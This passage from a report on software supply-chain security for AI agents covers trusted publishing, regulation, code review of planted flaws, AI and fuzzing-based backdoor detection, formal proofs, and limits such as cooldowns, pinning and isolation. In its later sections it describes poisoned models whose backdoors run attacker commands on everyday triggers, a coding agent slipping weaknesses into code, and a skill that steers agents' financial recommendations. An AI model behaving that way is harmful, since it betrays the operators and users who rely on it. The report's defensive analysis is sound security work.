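Supporters also argue that provenance systems close easier routes of attack. Trusted publishing removes the long-lived credentials that thieves used in several of the attacks on AI packages. Since October 2025, npm has also limited new tokens that can publish packages to a lifetime of seven days by default and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025).

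In May 2026, npm added an option that holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, as GitHub explains in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. Since September, maintainers have been able to approve a held release only after npm has scanned it for malware (GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

This reply is convincing for thefts like the one at LiteLLM in March. But Mozilla.ai goes too far when it says in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". Attackers can steal access to the code repository instead, as they did at Red Hat and at LiteLLM in October. One researcher quoted by BoostSecurity said the system merely turns GitHub's access tokens into "the new npm token".

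Trusted publishing does little to stop an insider who already has the right to publish. It helps in one way if the project forbids manual uploads, because the insider then has to send the malicious code through the project's repository, where other people can read it. How much this helps depends on whether anyone reads the code.

### What AI developers say they do

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect their unreleased model weights. This promise is mainly about theft and doesn't commit them to publish records of where their code or training data came from.

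Google has gone further for some of its ordinary software. The Hacker News reports that in May 2026 it announced a public ledger that lets people check that the Google apps on an Android phone are the versions Google meant to release. The ledger extends a system Google introduced for Pixel phones in 2021. It does not cover the data behind Google's models.

AI developers have a direct interest in such records because attackers also target the software these developers publish. The campaign that hit TanStack in May produced a malicious version of the official Python package from Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM was not affected because it connects to Mistral's models without using that package.

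### Legal duties and official advice

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take due care when they use other people's components, including open-source ones, and keep a software bill of materials.

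That list has to cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning those the product uses directly. A manufacturer could meet this minimum without listing a small library that its product uses only indirectly, such as the calendar library or, in many systems, xz. The Act doesn't generally require manufacturers to publish the list. Volunteers who maintain open-source software without a commercial purpose are largely exempt, so the duty to check their work falls on the companies that use it. Some AI agents may fall outside the Act, because it doesn't usually cover services that run only on the provider's computers.

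The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers must document the type and origin of their training data and publish a summary of it. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also protect them against cyberattacks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

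The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. It includes a standard form for the documentation and asks developers of the most capable models to protect unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. The public summary describes training data mostly in broad terms, such as its main sources and the most heavily used websites, so it would rarely help anyone find 250 poisoned pages.

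British and American agencies mostly give advice. In its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, the UK government asks developers to publish checksums for the model components they share and to record where and when they obtained public training data. In May 2025, US agencies including the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, along with British, Australian and New Zealand partners, advised organisations to track the origin of AI data and digitally sign changes to it.

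From 2022, the US government required federal agencies to obtain statements from their software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew this government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what assurances to ask for. Agencies can still require a software bill of materials in their contracts.

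## Code review and the difference between sabotage and error

If a project forbids manual uploads, a hostile insider has to put malicious code where other people can read it. According to the concealment premise, the code may get through anyway, because nobody reads it closely or the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Two identical bugs

Suppose two volunteers submit identical changes to two different libraries that read image files. The code copies a picture's caption into memory without first checking the caption's length, so an overlong caption can overwrite other data, which may let an attacker take control of the program. One volunteer forgot the check because she was tired, but someone paid the other to leave it out.

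If two volunteers submit the same faulty security check, one by mistake and the other on purpose, a reviewer cannot tell which is sabotage by reading the code. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the change. A reviewer might find that one volunteer had written the same check correctly a week earlier, had left similar gaps in other projects, or had pressed for a quick release. Investigators might later learn who exploited the flaw.

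Suspicious behavior by a contributor is seldom enough to show that a bug was deliberate. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 bugs of this kind is deliberate, and that saboteurs are 20 times as likely as honest contributors to both use a new account and push for a quick release. A bug from someone who did both would still have only about a 0.2% chance of being deliberate (20 ÷ 10,019). As long as sabotage is rare, most people who look suspicious will be innocent.

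Some code reveals intent. The xz backdoor accepted commands only from the holder of a secret key, and nobody writes that by accident. An attacker who wants to be able to claim a flaw was a mistake has to plant an error that programmers make, such as a missing length check. The attacker then gives up exclusive access, since anyone who notices the flaw can exploit it.

A reviewer who spots the missing check doesn't need to know why it is missing. The change is unsafe in both libraries, and the same correction repairs both. Intent affects what the project does next, such as whether it re-examines the volunteer's earlier work or revokes any publishing rights.

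### The "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They wanted to know whether someone could add vulnerabilities to open-source software by disguising them as small improvements. They called these disguised patches "hypocrite commits".

Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes the Linux news site LWN, counts five patches from two invented accounts. One was an ordinary fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. Another was harmless because their attempt to add a bug had failed. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had noticed the bug. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers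 did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that a review by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board also found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel.

This is a good result for the reviewers, but three patches are too few to estimate how often such a patch would get through. Even if reviewers normally let half of such patches through, they would reject three in a row one time in eight.

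In April 2021, more questionable patches arrived from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, took them for another experiment and banned all contributions from the university, as HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* recounts. The Linux Technical Advisory Board soon concluded that the new patches appeared honest. Kroah-Hartman had good reason to be suspicious after the earlier deception, but he seems to have mistaken error for sabotage.

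The board then re-examined 435 earlier changes from the university. It found that 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and 25 had contained mistakes that later changes had already fixed. So about 15% of these accepted changes contained a mistake. The rate for other contributors may be lower, since some of the university's patches came from students trying out experimental bug-finding tools. But these mistakes are better evidence for the concealment premise than the three rejected patches are. If dozens of honest errors can pass review in a project as closely watched as the kernel, a planted flaw that looks like an honest error probably can too.

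The researchers had tested the maintainers without their consent. MetaFilter's *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021) reports that they and their university's ethics board had apparently decided that this was not human-subjects research. Many developers disagreed. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* describes complaints that the study had little outside oversight, wasted developers' time and might have endangered the kernel's users. The Linux Foundation and its Technical Advisory Board asked for a full list of the flawed patches and for the paper to be withdrawn. The researchers apologised and withdrew it.

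Warning every reviewer would have spoiled the test, but the researchers could have asked the kernel's leaders for permission, much as a company's security team does before sending fake phishing emails to staff.

The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed". It also listed an account a visiting student had used to send four patches, which the board had missed. Even with the university's help, it was hard to list everything one group had submitted.

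### What each kind of review covers

When a project has a single maintainer, review covers only other people's changes, so an attacker who becomes the maintainer faces no review. Przymus and Durieux use core-js, a JavaScript library with 32 million downloads a week, to show how much can depend on one person. Since the attack on xz, a long-time contributor has become that project's second main maintainer.

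A project with two maintainers can require that one approve the other's changes. This helps against a lone insider, including one who turns hostile after years of honest work. It fails if one attacker controls both accounts, as in the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, or if the second approver trusts the first and barely reads the change. Small projects may also have nobody else who understands the code well enough to judge it.

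A contributor's employer can review a change before the contributor submits it. After the Minnesota affair, the Technical Advisory Board recommended an internal review process for patches, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. Such a process would shift some of the reviewing from volunteers to an institution with paid staff. It would also give a company some oversight of employees who contribute to outside projects, although an employee who wanted to plant a flaw could use a private account.

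The company that runs an agent can read each package update before installing it, whatever the package's maintainers did, but the volume of code makes this difficult. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a malicious release of the file-transfer program vsFTPd that differed from the previous version by 1,407 lines in five files. Seven of those lines were enough to reveal the backdoor. A company would have to find such lines in updates to thousands of packages.

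Reviewers can also examine the files that users download, which may differ from the public source code, as happened with xz. In 2010 and 2011, attackers replaced the official downloads of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, with versions containing backdoors, which the projects distributed for several days. In 2021, attackers instead broke into the server that held the public source code of PHP, a programming language for websites, and added a backdoor there. Developers caught it before it reached an official release.

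### The time that review takes

Maintainers now receive many more submissions because AI makes them easy to produce. The best figures concern reports of security flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a study of AI bug-finding, reports that the project behind the file-transfer tool curl permanently stopped paying for such reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for these reports, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because there were too many to check.

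If 5% of reports describe real flaws, a maintainer has to read an average of 20 to find one. A pull request may take longer to assess than a report, since the reviewer has to work out what the new code does as well as whether the problem it claims to fix exists. In a small project, the same few people usually do both jobs, and they might rush their review of an attacker's change because it arrived in a busy week.

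More requests can also lead maintainers to reject more of them without reading them closely. This would stop some planted flaws along with many useful fixes, but it would favour contributors the maintainers already know, and Jia Tan was a known contributor by 2024.

### Automatic detection of planted flaws

Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool that checks each change or release for hidden functions without using a language model. Lily runs the new version of a program on many automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing, and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. If an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version, and the old version doesn't react to that input in the same way, Lily raises an alarm and identifies the changed lines responsible.

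The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, using 63 changes and releases with real or invented backdoors and 482 harmless ones. They ran each test for ten minutes and repeated it 20 times. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases, and it found every backdoor at least once. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless changes and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases.

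Lily's detection rate depends heavily on how well a project's own test programs exercise its code. Lily caught the ProFTPD backdoor in only 34 of 80 runs on releases, because the older versions had rudimentary tests. Kokkonis and colleagues think Lily would probably have prevented the real attacks on ProFTPD, vsFTPd and PHP, but they don't make the same claim for xz. Lily isn't designed to find a missing length check, because that adds no hidden function. Ordinary fuzzing, which looks for crashes, is better suited to that.

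Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) set language models a harder test in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They planted backdoors in web servers and other network programs, then gave AI agents only the compiled programs (the machine code that a computer runs) and tools for analysing them. An agent had to report whether there was a backdoor and, in most tasks, where it began. The researchers had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person would find them fairly easily.

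In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Models reported nonexistent problems in 28% of their checks on clean programs. Results varied a good deal between models, and one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. The whole test had only 33 tasks, though, so that version's true false alarm rate could easily be several per cent.

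Opus 4.6 missed one backdoor even though it had found the right function and detected that the function could run commands. It treated this as part of the program's normal work and did not check who could supply the commands. Kroah-Hartman had made the opposite mistake by treating errors as sabotage.

Planted backdoors are rare, so even with a modest false alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber discoveries. The last two columns of this table are calculated for a hypothetical 100,000 changes or programs, ten of which contain a backdoor.

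| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean code | Expected discoveries | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, single changes | 90% | 0.2% | 9 | About 200 |
| Lily, whole releases | 83% | 4.3% | 8 | About 4,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, compiled programs | 49% | 17% | 5 | About 17,000 |

The comparison is unfair to the language model, because Lily could compare the new version with the old one, while Gemini had only a single compiled program. Models should also do better with source code, which keeps the names and structure that compilation removes. For practical malware detection, Grabowski and colleagues would want a false alarm rate below 0.001%, or about one false alarm in this example.

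The models in the test are also old now. The best score in Quesma's results rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. Current models are considerably stronger, so they would probably score above 49%.

AI review already works on a large scale for the somewhat easier task of recognising programs that are malicious as a whole. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that on 18 October 2025, VirusTotal's system examined 9,981 Apple programs that were new to the service. The system found several pieces of malware that no antivirus product had detected, and helped identify 30 harmless programs that antivirus products had wrongly flagged. These results don't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how much malware the system missed.

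### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification replaces a reviewer's judgement with a mathematical proof. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model tries again, so its errors do little harm. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

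Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries. The work, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many inputs to see whether it crashes, but these try only some of the possible inputs. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input below 64 megabytes (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

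If one of these proofs covered the image library in the thought experiment, code without the length check would fail the checker whichever volunteer wrote it, because the proof depends only on what the code can do. A saboteur could therefore no longer pass off that kind of flaw as an accident.

Many other planted flaws would remain possible:

- A program that accepts a secret password finishes normally and makes no memory error, so it can satisfy the specification.
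- A flaw may be in a part of the library that the test programs never reach, or may appear only when several tasks run at once. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time.
- The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers use x86 processors and therefore run different compiled files. If someone tampered with an x86 release, the proof would still be valid for the RISC-V version.
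- Model weights, training data and the written instructions in a skill have no comparable specification to check against.

The processor gap may close. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the companies believe is the first published proof covering everything a compiled x86 Linux program does while it runs. Proving things about the compiled file also means users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

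Secret passwords and missing permission checks are harder to rule out, because somebody first has to write down who should have access to what. An error that breaks such an unwritten rule is called a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Its researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. AI review could complement proofs in finding these bugs.

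A specification can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which an AI model had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never be true, and the false statement became provable. In another study they cite, an agent produced formal statements that passed the checker's basic tests 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

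Anthropic's method avoids part of this problem. The proofs are about the compiled programs, not an AI's description of them, and the specifications come from the libraries' existing tests. But those tests were written to catch crashes, so the proofs guarantee little beyond the absence of crashes. If projects start to rely on stronger specifications, reviewers will have to read any change to a specification as carefully as they now read code.

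### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws with its model Mythos Preview. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6% as real, according to Techzine, far more than the 5% of reports to curl's maintainers that were real. Capable models can evidently produce useful reports, but paying strangers for reports also attracts people who submit whatever their model writes.

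As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The true share may be higher, since some reports were recent and maintainers don't always announce a fix. People review each report before disclosure, which saves maintainers some work, but maintainers still have to write and test the fix. Presumably nearly all of these flaws are honest mistakes, but the reports and patches would look the same if someone had planted a few of them.

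Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the same model, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Microsoft also scans its code with the model and expects its security updates to keep growing for some time.

Developers disclose much less about how they review code that their own models write, although AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. In one example recounted by Tolmach and Klaus, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the company's toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good way to find bugs but not a proof that the toolkit is correct, because nobody had established that the description matched the code.

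Cherny's example leaves open who must approve a change before it goes into a product. This matters if a model writes the change and a copy of it reviews the change, because both may have the same blind spots. If poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor, the copy has it too.

### Whether AI review will favour defenders

The best argument for the defenders is that AI models could read every update to every dependency. People can't, and most open-source code has had few careful readers. Defenders could also recheck old code whenever a better model came out, whereas an attacker has to choose the hiding place once. A flaw planted in 2026 and meant to last five years would have to escape the models of 2031 as well as today's. Mozilla's experience shows how much a newer model can find in code that an earlier one had already searched.

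Defenders also need only one reviewer to catch a flaw. When checking releases, Lily missed a backdoor in about one run in six, but it found every backdoor within 20 runs. Lily's runs differ by chance, but language models may repeat one another's mistakes. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that did not exist, even though some had instructions to look for reasons to reject the finding. A single practical test disproved it. Agents that can agree on an imaginary flaw might also agree that a real one is harmless, so adding a different kind of check is safer than adding another copy of the same model.

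The main argument that defenders are at a disadvantage is that they need people to judge every alarm and repair every confirmed flaw. If maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported, finding more will not by itself make their users safer. A growing list of confirmed but unpatched flaws could even help an attacker who obtained it. This bottleneck may ease as models learn to write and test repairs, but people would still have to review them.

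AI review will probably make it harder to hide a backdoor in popular source code for years, which was the plan in the xz attack. It will help less with obscure packages unless someone pays to have them read. It could stop thieves like those who compromised LiteLLM only if it finished before a release reached users.

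## Limiting what a planted flaw can do

Review can stop a bad release only if it finishes before users install the new version. When it doesn't, the damage depends on how many systems install the release and what the flaw can reach on each one. Operators can reduce both without knowing the flaw exists.

### Exposure as a quantity

The exposure from a bad release is the number of installations during its exposure window, with each installation weighted by what the flaw can reach there. A rough formula is:

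E ≈ r × t × s × w

Here r is the package's normal number of downloads per minute, t is the number of minutes the bad version is available, s is the share of installations that take the newest version, and w is the average weight.

When s and w are both 1, the formula gives the largest number of downloads to expect at the normal rate. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 3.4 million downloads a day. SafeDep puts agent-framework's at about 192,000 downloads a month.

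| Bad release | Normal downloads per minute | Minutes | Maximum downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March, by the maintainers' estimate of the window | 2,361 | 40 | About 94,000 |
| LiteLLM, March, by PyPI's record of the window | 2,361 | 152 | About 359,000 |
| agent-framework, until SafeDep flagged it | 4.4 | 22 | About 100 |
| agent-framework, until PyPI removed both versions | 4.4 | 45 | About 200 |

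PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad LiteLLM versions, about a third of the maximum for the longer window. Many installations were pinned to an older version, and PyPI also assumes a lower normal download rate than Snyk does. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, which it took to be the whole window.

Even an exact count of downloads usually overstates the number of affected systems. FutureSearch treats each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 as a separate environment in which the malware ran, although one build server may account for many of them. Another 14,532 downloads were of version 1.82.7, whose malware ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway server, so developers who used only the rest of the library were not affected. A download count can occasionally be too low, since a company may download a package once and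 copy it to hundreds of machines.

The weights matter at least as much as the count. A stolen laptop key usually opens one person's accounts, while a build server may hold credentials for publishing software that many others install. Suppose each laptop counts as 1, and a server's credentials give a thief a 1% chance of producing another bad release that reaches 100,000 machines. The server then counts as about 1,000 for that reason alone. LiteLLM had a similar compromise, in which a token stolen from one project's build pipeline led to all 119,000 downloads.

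A planted flaw could also do a lot of damage in some of the software around agents because, as Snyk points out, security scanners and model gateways need broad access to do their work.

### What a waiting period would have prevented

An operator who waits a few days before installing new releases avoids any that the registry removes first. Three days would easily have been enough for LiteLLM and agent-framework. A seven-day wait would have ended about a day too early for postmark-mcp. The first bad version of xz was public for nearly five weeks, so even a 30-day wait would have ended four days before Freund published his findings. Event-stream's malicious dependency lasted 78 days.

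Most people did escape the xz backdoor by waiting, but for much longer. The bad versions had mostly reached pre-release editions of Linux, while the stable edition of a distribution like Debian consists of older software that has already been tested.

William Woodruff, who has campaigned for waiting periods since November 2025, examined ten prominent attacks and found that eight were stopped in less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports his estimate that waiting a week or two would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. That estimate is probably too high for planted flaws in general, because a list of known attacks leaves out any that are still hidden.

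For popular packages, the benefit can be very large. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for roughly two hours, and people would normally download these packages about 24 million times in that period.

GitHub reviewed 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and found that waiting before installing new releases could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious ones. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or sabotage by maintainers. This is slightly too pessimistic about sabotage, because the sabotaged versions of colors and faker broke programs immediately, which gave people good reason to investigate at once.

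Few projects used waiting periods at first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had turned on Dependabot's waiting period, most often set to seven days. None of the 135 had abandoned it completely, which suggests that the delay was tolerable, but the study did not measure whether it prevented any attacks.

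Since July, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a package release before proposing a version update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Many package managers have added similar settings.

These settings can fail without anyone noticing. One repository in Tanaka and colleagues' data had a misnamed setting, so its waiting period had no effect. Nesbitt's *package manager trends* (2026) describes an old version of the installer pnpm ignoring the setting. A delay set for one project also doesn't protect a developer or an agent who installs a package outside that project, so PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine.

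### If everyone waits

If everyone waited three days, the flaw might go unnoticed for three days longer, depending on how people find flaws.

Suppose a share q of installations wait. If a scanner finds the flaw after a fixed time, and before the wait ends, exposure falls from E to (1 − q)E. But if the flaw is found only after a certain number of victims notice something odd, fewer early installations mean a longer search. About the same number of people are harmed, and the wait only shifts the harm onto others. If the search takes longer than the wait, the wait doesn't protect even the people who waited.

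Some planted flaws have been found by scanning, and others by people running the affected software. SafeDep's scanner flagged both bad versions of agent-framework without anyone having to fall victim first. Callum McMahon, a developer at FutureSearch, discovered the malware in LiteLLM after his computer ran out of memory while he was testing an MCP plugin that installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running a pre-release system.

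Woodruff replies that security companies and registries have strong reasons to search new releases immediately, and that some people will always want the newest version. His reply is convincing for malware that steals passwords as soon as it is installed, which scanners recognise well. It is weaker for a flaw that can be noticed only when the code is used, because early users then do much of the searching.

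Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait to install new releases rely on others getting hacked first. He would rather have the registry hold each release for a few days so that scanners and volunteers could examine it before anyone else could install it. The registry could also tell maintainers that a release was waiting, which would have been useful at LiteLLM in March and at Microsoft, where someone uploaded releases without the maintainers' knowledge. Paterson wants a similar queue for the written instructions that agents load.

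A delay at the registry would protect people who had never configured anything, and Woodruff agrees that it would be better in principle. But he doubts that registries could easily end instant publication now that developers expect it. A short queue also would not catch everything. Debian, which Paterson uses as his model, holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing branch, and the first malicious version of xz still got through.

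### The cost of a late fix

Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. In December 2025, Amazon saw attackers exploit a serious flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites, within hours of its disclosure (Paganini, 2025, *AWS*). A website that waited a week to install the fix would have been open to attack for most of that time.

Attackers are also getting faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* cites figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that the median time for a newly published flaw to appear on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025. A seven-day wait before updating is now longer than that median. But the figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it is a poor guide to the risk of delaying ordinary updates.

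Most tools deal with this by exempting security fixes from the delay. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and several other tools lift the delay when a published warning makes an update urgent. The exemption works only if somebody has identified the release as a fix. It also gives attackers a reason to present a malicious release as an urgent repair, although a public security warning would attract the attention they want to avoid.

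### Fixed versions

Pinning an agent's dependencies also keeps out unwanted releases, but the effect depends on which ones the operator pins.

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates for a large sample of npm projects. In the simulation, pinning only direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable software. In projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, this pinning did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could increase it. About 26% of the GitHub projects studied had that many dependencies.

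The surprising increase occurs because npm installs both versions when two packages need incompatible versions of a third, and pinning makes such conflicts more common. Transitive dependencies can also still change despite pinning. Users of Microsoft's agent-framework had a similar problem in November, because even a pinned version allowed new releases of four related packages.

A lockfile avoids this by fixing the version of every dependency, but only for the application that uses it. Library authors can't pass their lockfiles on to their users. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Anyone who newly installed a package in that 88% could have received the malware, even if the package's own lockfile specified a safe version.

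He and his colleagues think a coordinated effort would do more. In their simulation, pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen npm packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their pinned dependencies on to users. The maintainers of those packages would then have to deliver security fixes promptly, because everyone downstream would depend on them.

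A lockfile works well with a waiting period, because the lockfile prevents unplanned changes and the wait gives others time to examine a release before the operator adopts it.

### Limits after installation

Some flaws will still get through, including any an operator installed before the limits were in place. Other measures reduce w, the amount a flaw can reach. These measures affect a bad package, which acts as soon as its code runs, differently from a poisoned model, which can act only through the surrounding program.

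| Limit | Effect on a bad package | Effect on a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Hides files and keys kept outside the isolated area | Confines the commands the model requests |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Reduce what a thief can use, and for how long | Reduce what the agent can misuse |
| Restricted network access | Can stop stolen data from leaving | Can also stop the agent from fetching an attacker's program |
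| Human approval | Little, because the package doesn't have to ask | Gives a person the chance to refuse |
| Checks on commands | Little, for the same reason | Can block recognisably dangerous requests |

Waiting and pinning do little to protect against a poisoned model. A backdoor may go unnoticed for years, so no practical wait would be long enough, and an operator who pins the model also keeps the backdoor.

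### Isolation, credentials and network access

Isolation means running a program in a container or virtual machine with access to only the files the program needs. Its value depends on what the operator puts inside. The agent-framework malware searched for keys in the settings of the program that loaded it, so a container holding those keys would not have protected them.

A container with too many rights can also let an attacker reach beyond it. The LiteLLM malware had a routine for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. According to Snyk, if the infected container had a sufficiently powerful access token, the malware would read secrets belonging to other containers and try to take over the underlying machines. Without that token, it could have stolen only what was inside the infected container.

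Expiry dates help mainly when a thief waits before using a stolen key. NuGet recently cut the maximum lifetime of its publishing keys from 365 days to 30, so a key stolen at a random point in its life now works for about 15 more days on average, instead of about six months. That is still enough time for an attacker as fast as the one at LiteLLM in October, who was trying stolen cloud logins within about four and a half hours.

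Credentials that last only minutes are much better, but malware on a machine that can request new ones may request them too, as the agent-framework malware tried to. Narrow rights limit the damage even then, because a new token that can only read one database can't be used to publish a package.

Restricting network access works best when an operator can list the few addresses a program needs. LiteLLM's attackers sent stolen data to an address they had registered the day before, which resembled the project's own. A person skimming the traffic might have accepted it, but a list of permitted addresses would have blocked it. Such a list would also stop the poisoned agents built by Hu and colleagues, unless it included the attacker's address, because the planted command had to download a program before it could do anything else.

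An attacker can get around a list of permitted services by using one of the services on it. For example, the postmark-mcp developer copied messages by email, which the tool had to be able to send. An agent that browses the web for its user can't work with a short list.

### Approval and checks on commands

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because some triggers are everyday text, and removing that text from the agent's input would make the agent less useful. Their suggestions include lists of permitted commands, human confirmation of risky commands, and a second model that screens each request. They did not test any of these on their poisoned agents.

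The operator's response to a blocked command can matter more than the accuracy of the check. Suppose a poisoned agent requests a harmful command 32 times, and a reviewer has an independent 95% chance of catching each request. If the reviewer refuses the bad commands but the agent keeps running, the chance that at least one gets through is 81% (1 − 0.95³²). If the operator shuts the agent down at the first refusal, an attack can succeed only if the reviewer misses the first command, which has a 5% chance of happening.

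If most alarms are false, shutting an agent down in response will usually stop harmless work. The command that Hu and colleagues planted downloads a program and runs it immediately, which is easy to recognise. But Li and colleagues found that honest authors on ClawHub also tell users to install software this way, so a rule against it would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. People who have to approve many harmless requests may also stop reading them carefully.

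Li and colleagues recommend that the program surrounding the agent pass text from web pages and documents to the skill purely as data, which requires no judgement about individual commands. In their tests, most planted commands ran because the agent pasted such text into its own command line, which then treated part of it as an instruction. The change would stop those attacks, but not a poisoned model that writes a harmful command itself.

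Checks on commands also can't do much when the harm lies in the agent's normal output. Hu and colleagues worry about a poisoned coding agent that adds a subtle weakness to each program it edits. Forbidding the agent to edit code isn't an option, since that is its job, and the proper defence would be to review the code. They did not test whether an attacker could plant such behaviour through pretraining data.

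### Whether the source of a flaw still matters

If an agent can do little harm whatever code it runs, its operator might not need to know whether a flaw came from a saboteur, a thief or an honest mistake. This is attractive because investigators often can't tell, and the same limits, such as giving the agent a key that can only read one calendar, work in every case.

But a useful agent often needs to do things that would be harmful in other circumstances. An agent that buys train tickets must be able to spend money, and one that answers email must be able to send it. An operator can require approval for large payments or unfamiliar recipients, but some harmful actions will look like the agent's ordinary work. The money-radar skill, for example, changed which financial products agents recommended without making them do anything forbidden.

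The software that enforces the limits can also have flaws. Over sixteen weeks in 2026, Nesbitt collected reports of security fixes in package managers and related tools. In fourteen of those weeks, developers fixed at least one bug that could let a file end up outside its intended folder. The affected tools included Docker and Podman, which many operators use to isolate programs. These bugs were presumably accidental, and the fixes don't show that anyone exploited them. But a saboteur could plant a similar bug in isolation software, making its limits unreliable for every agent that used it.

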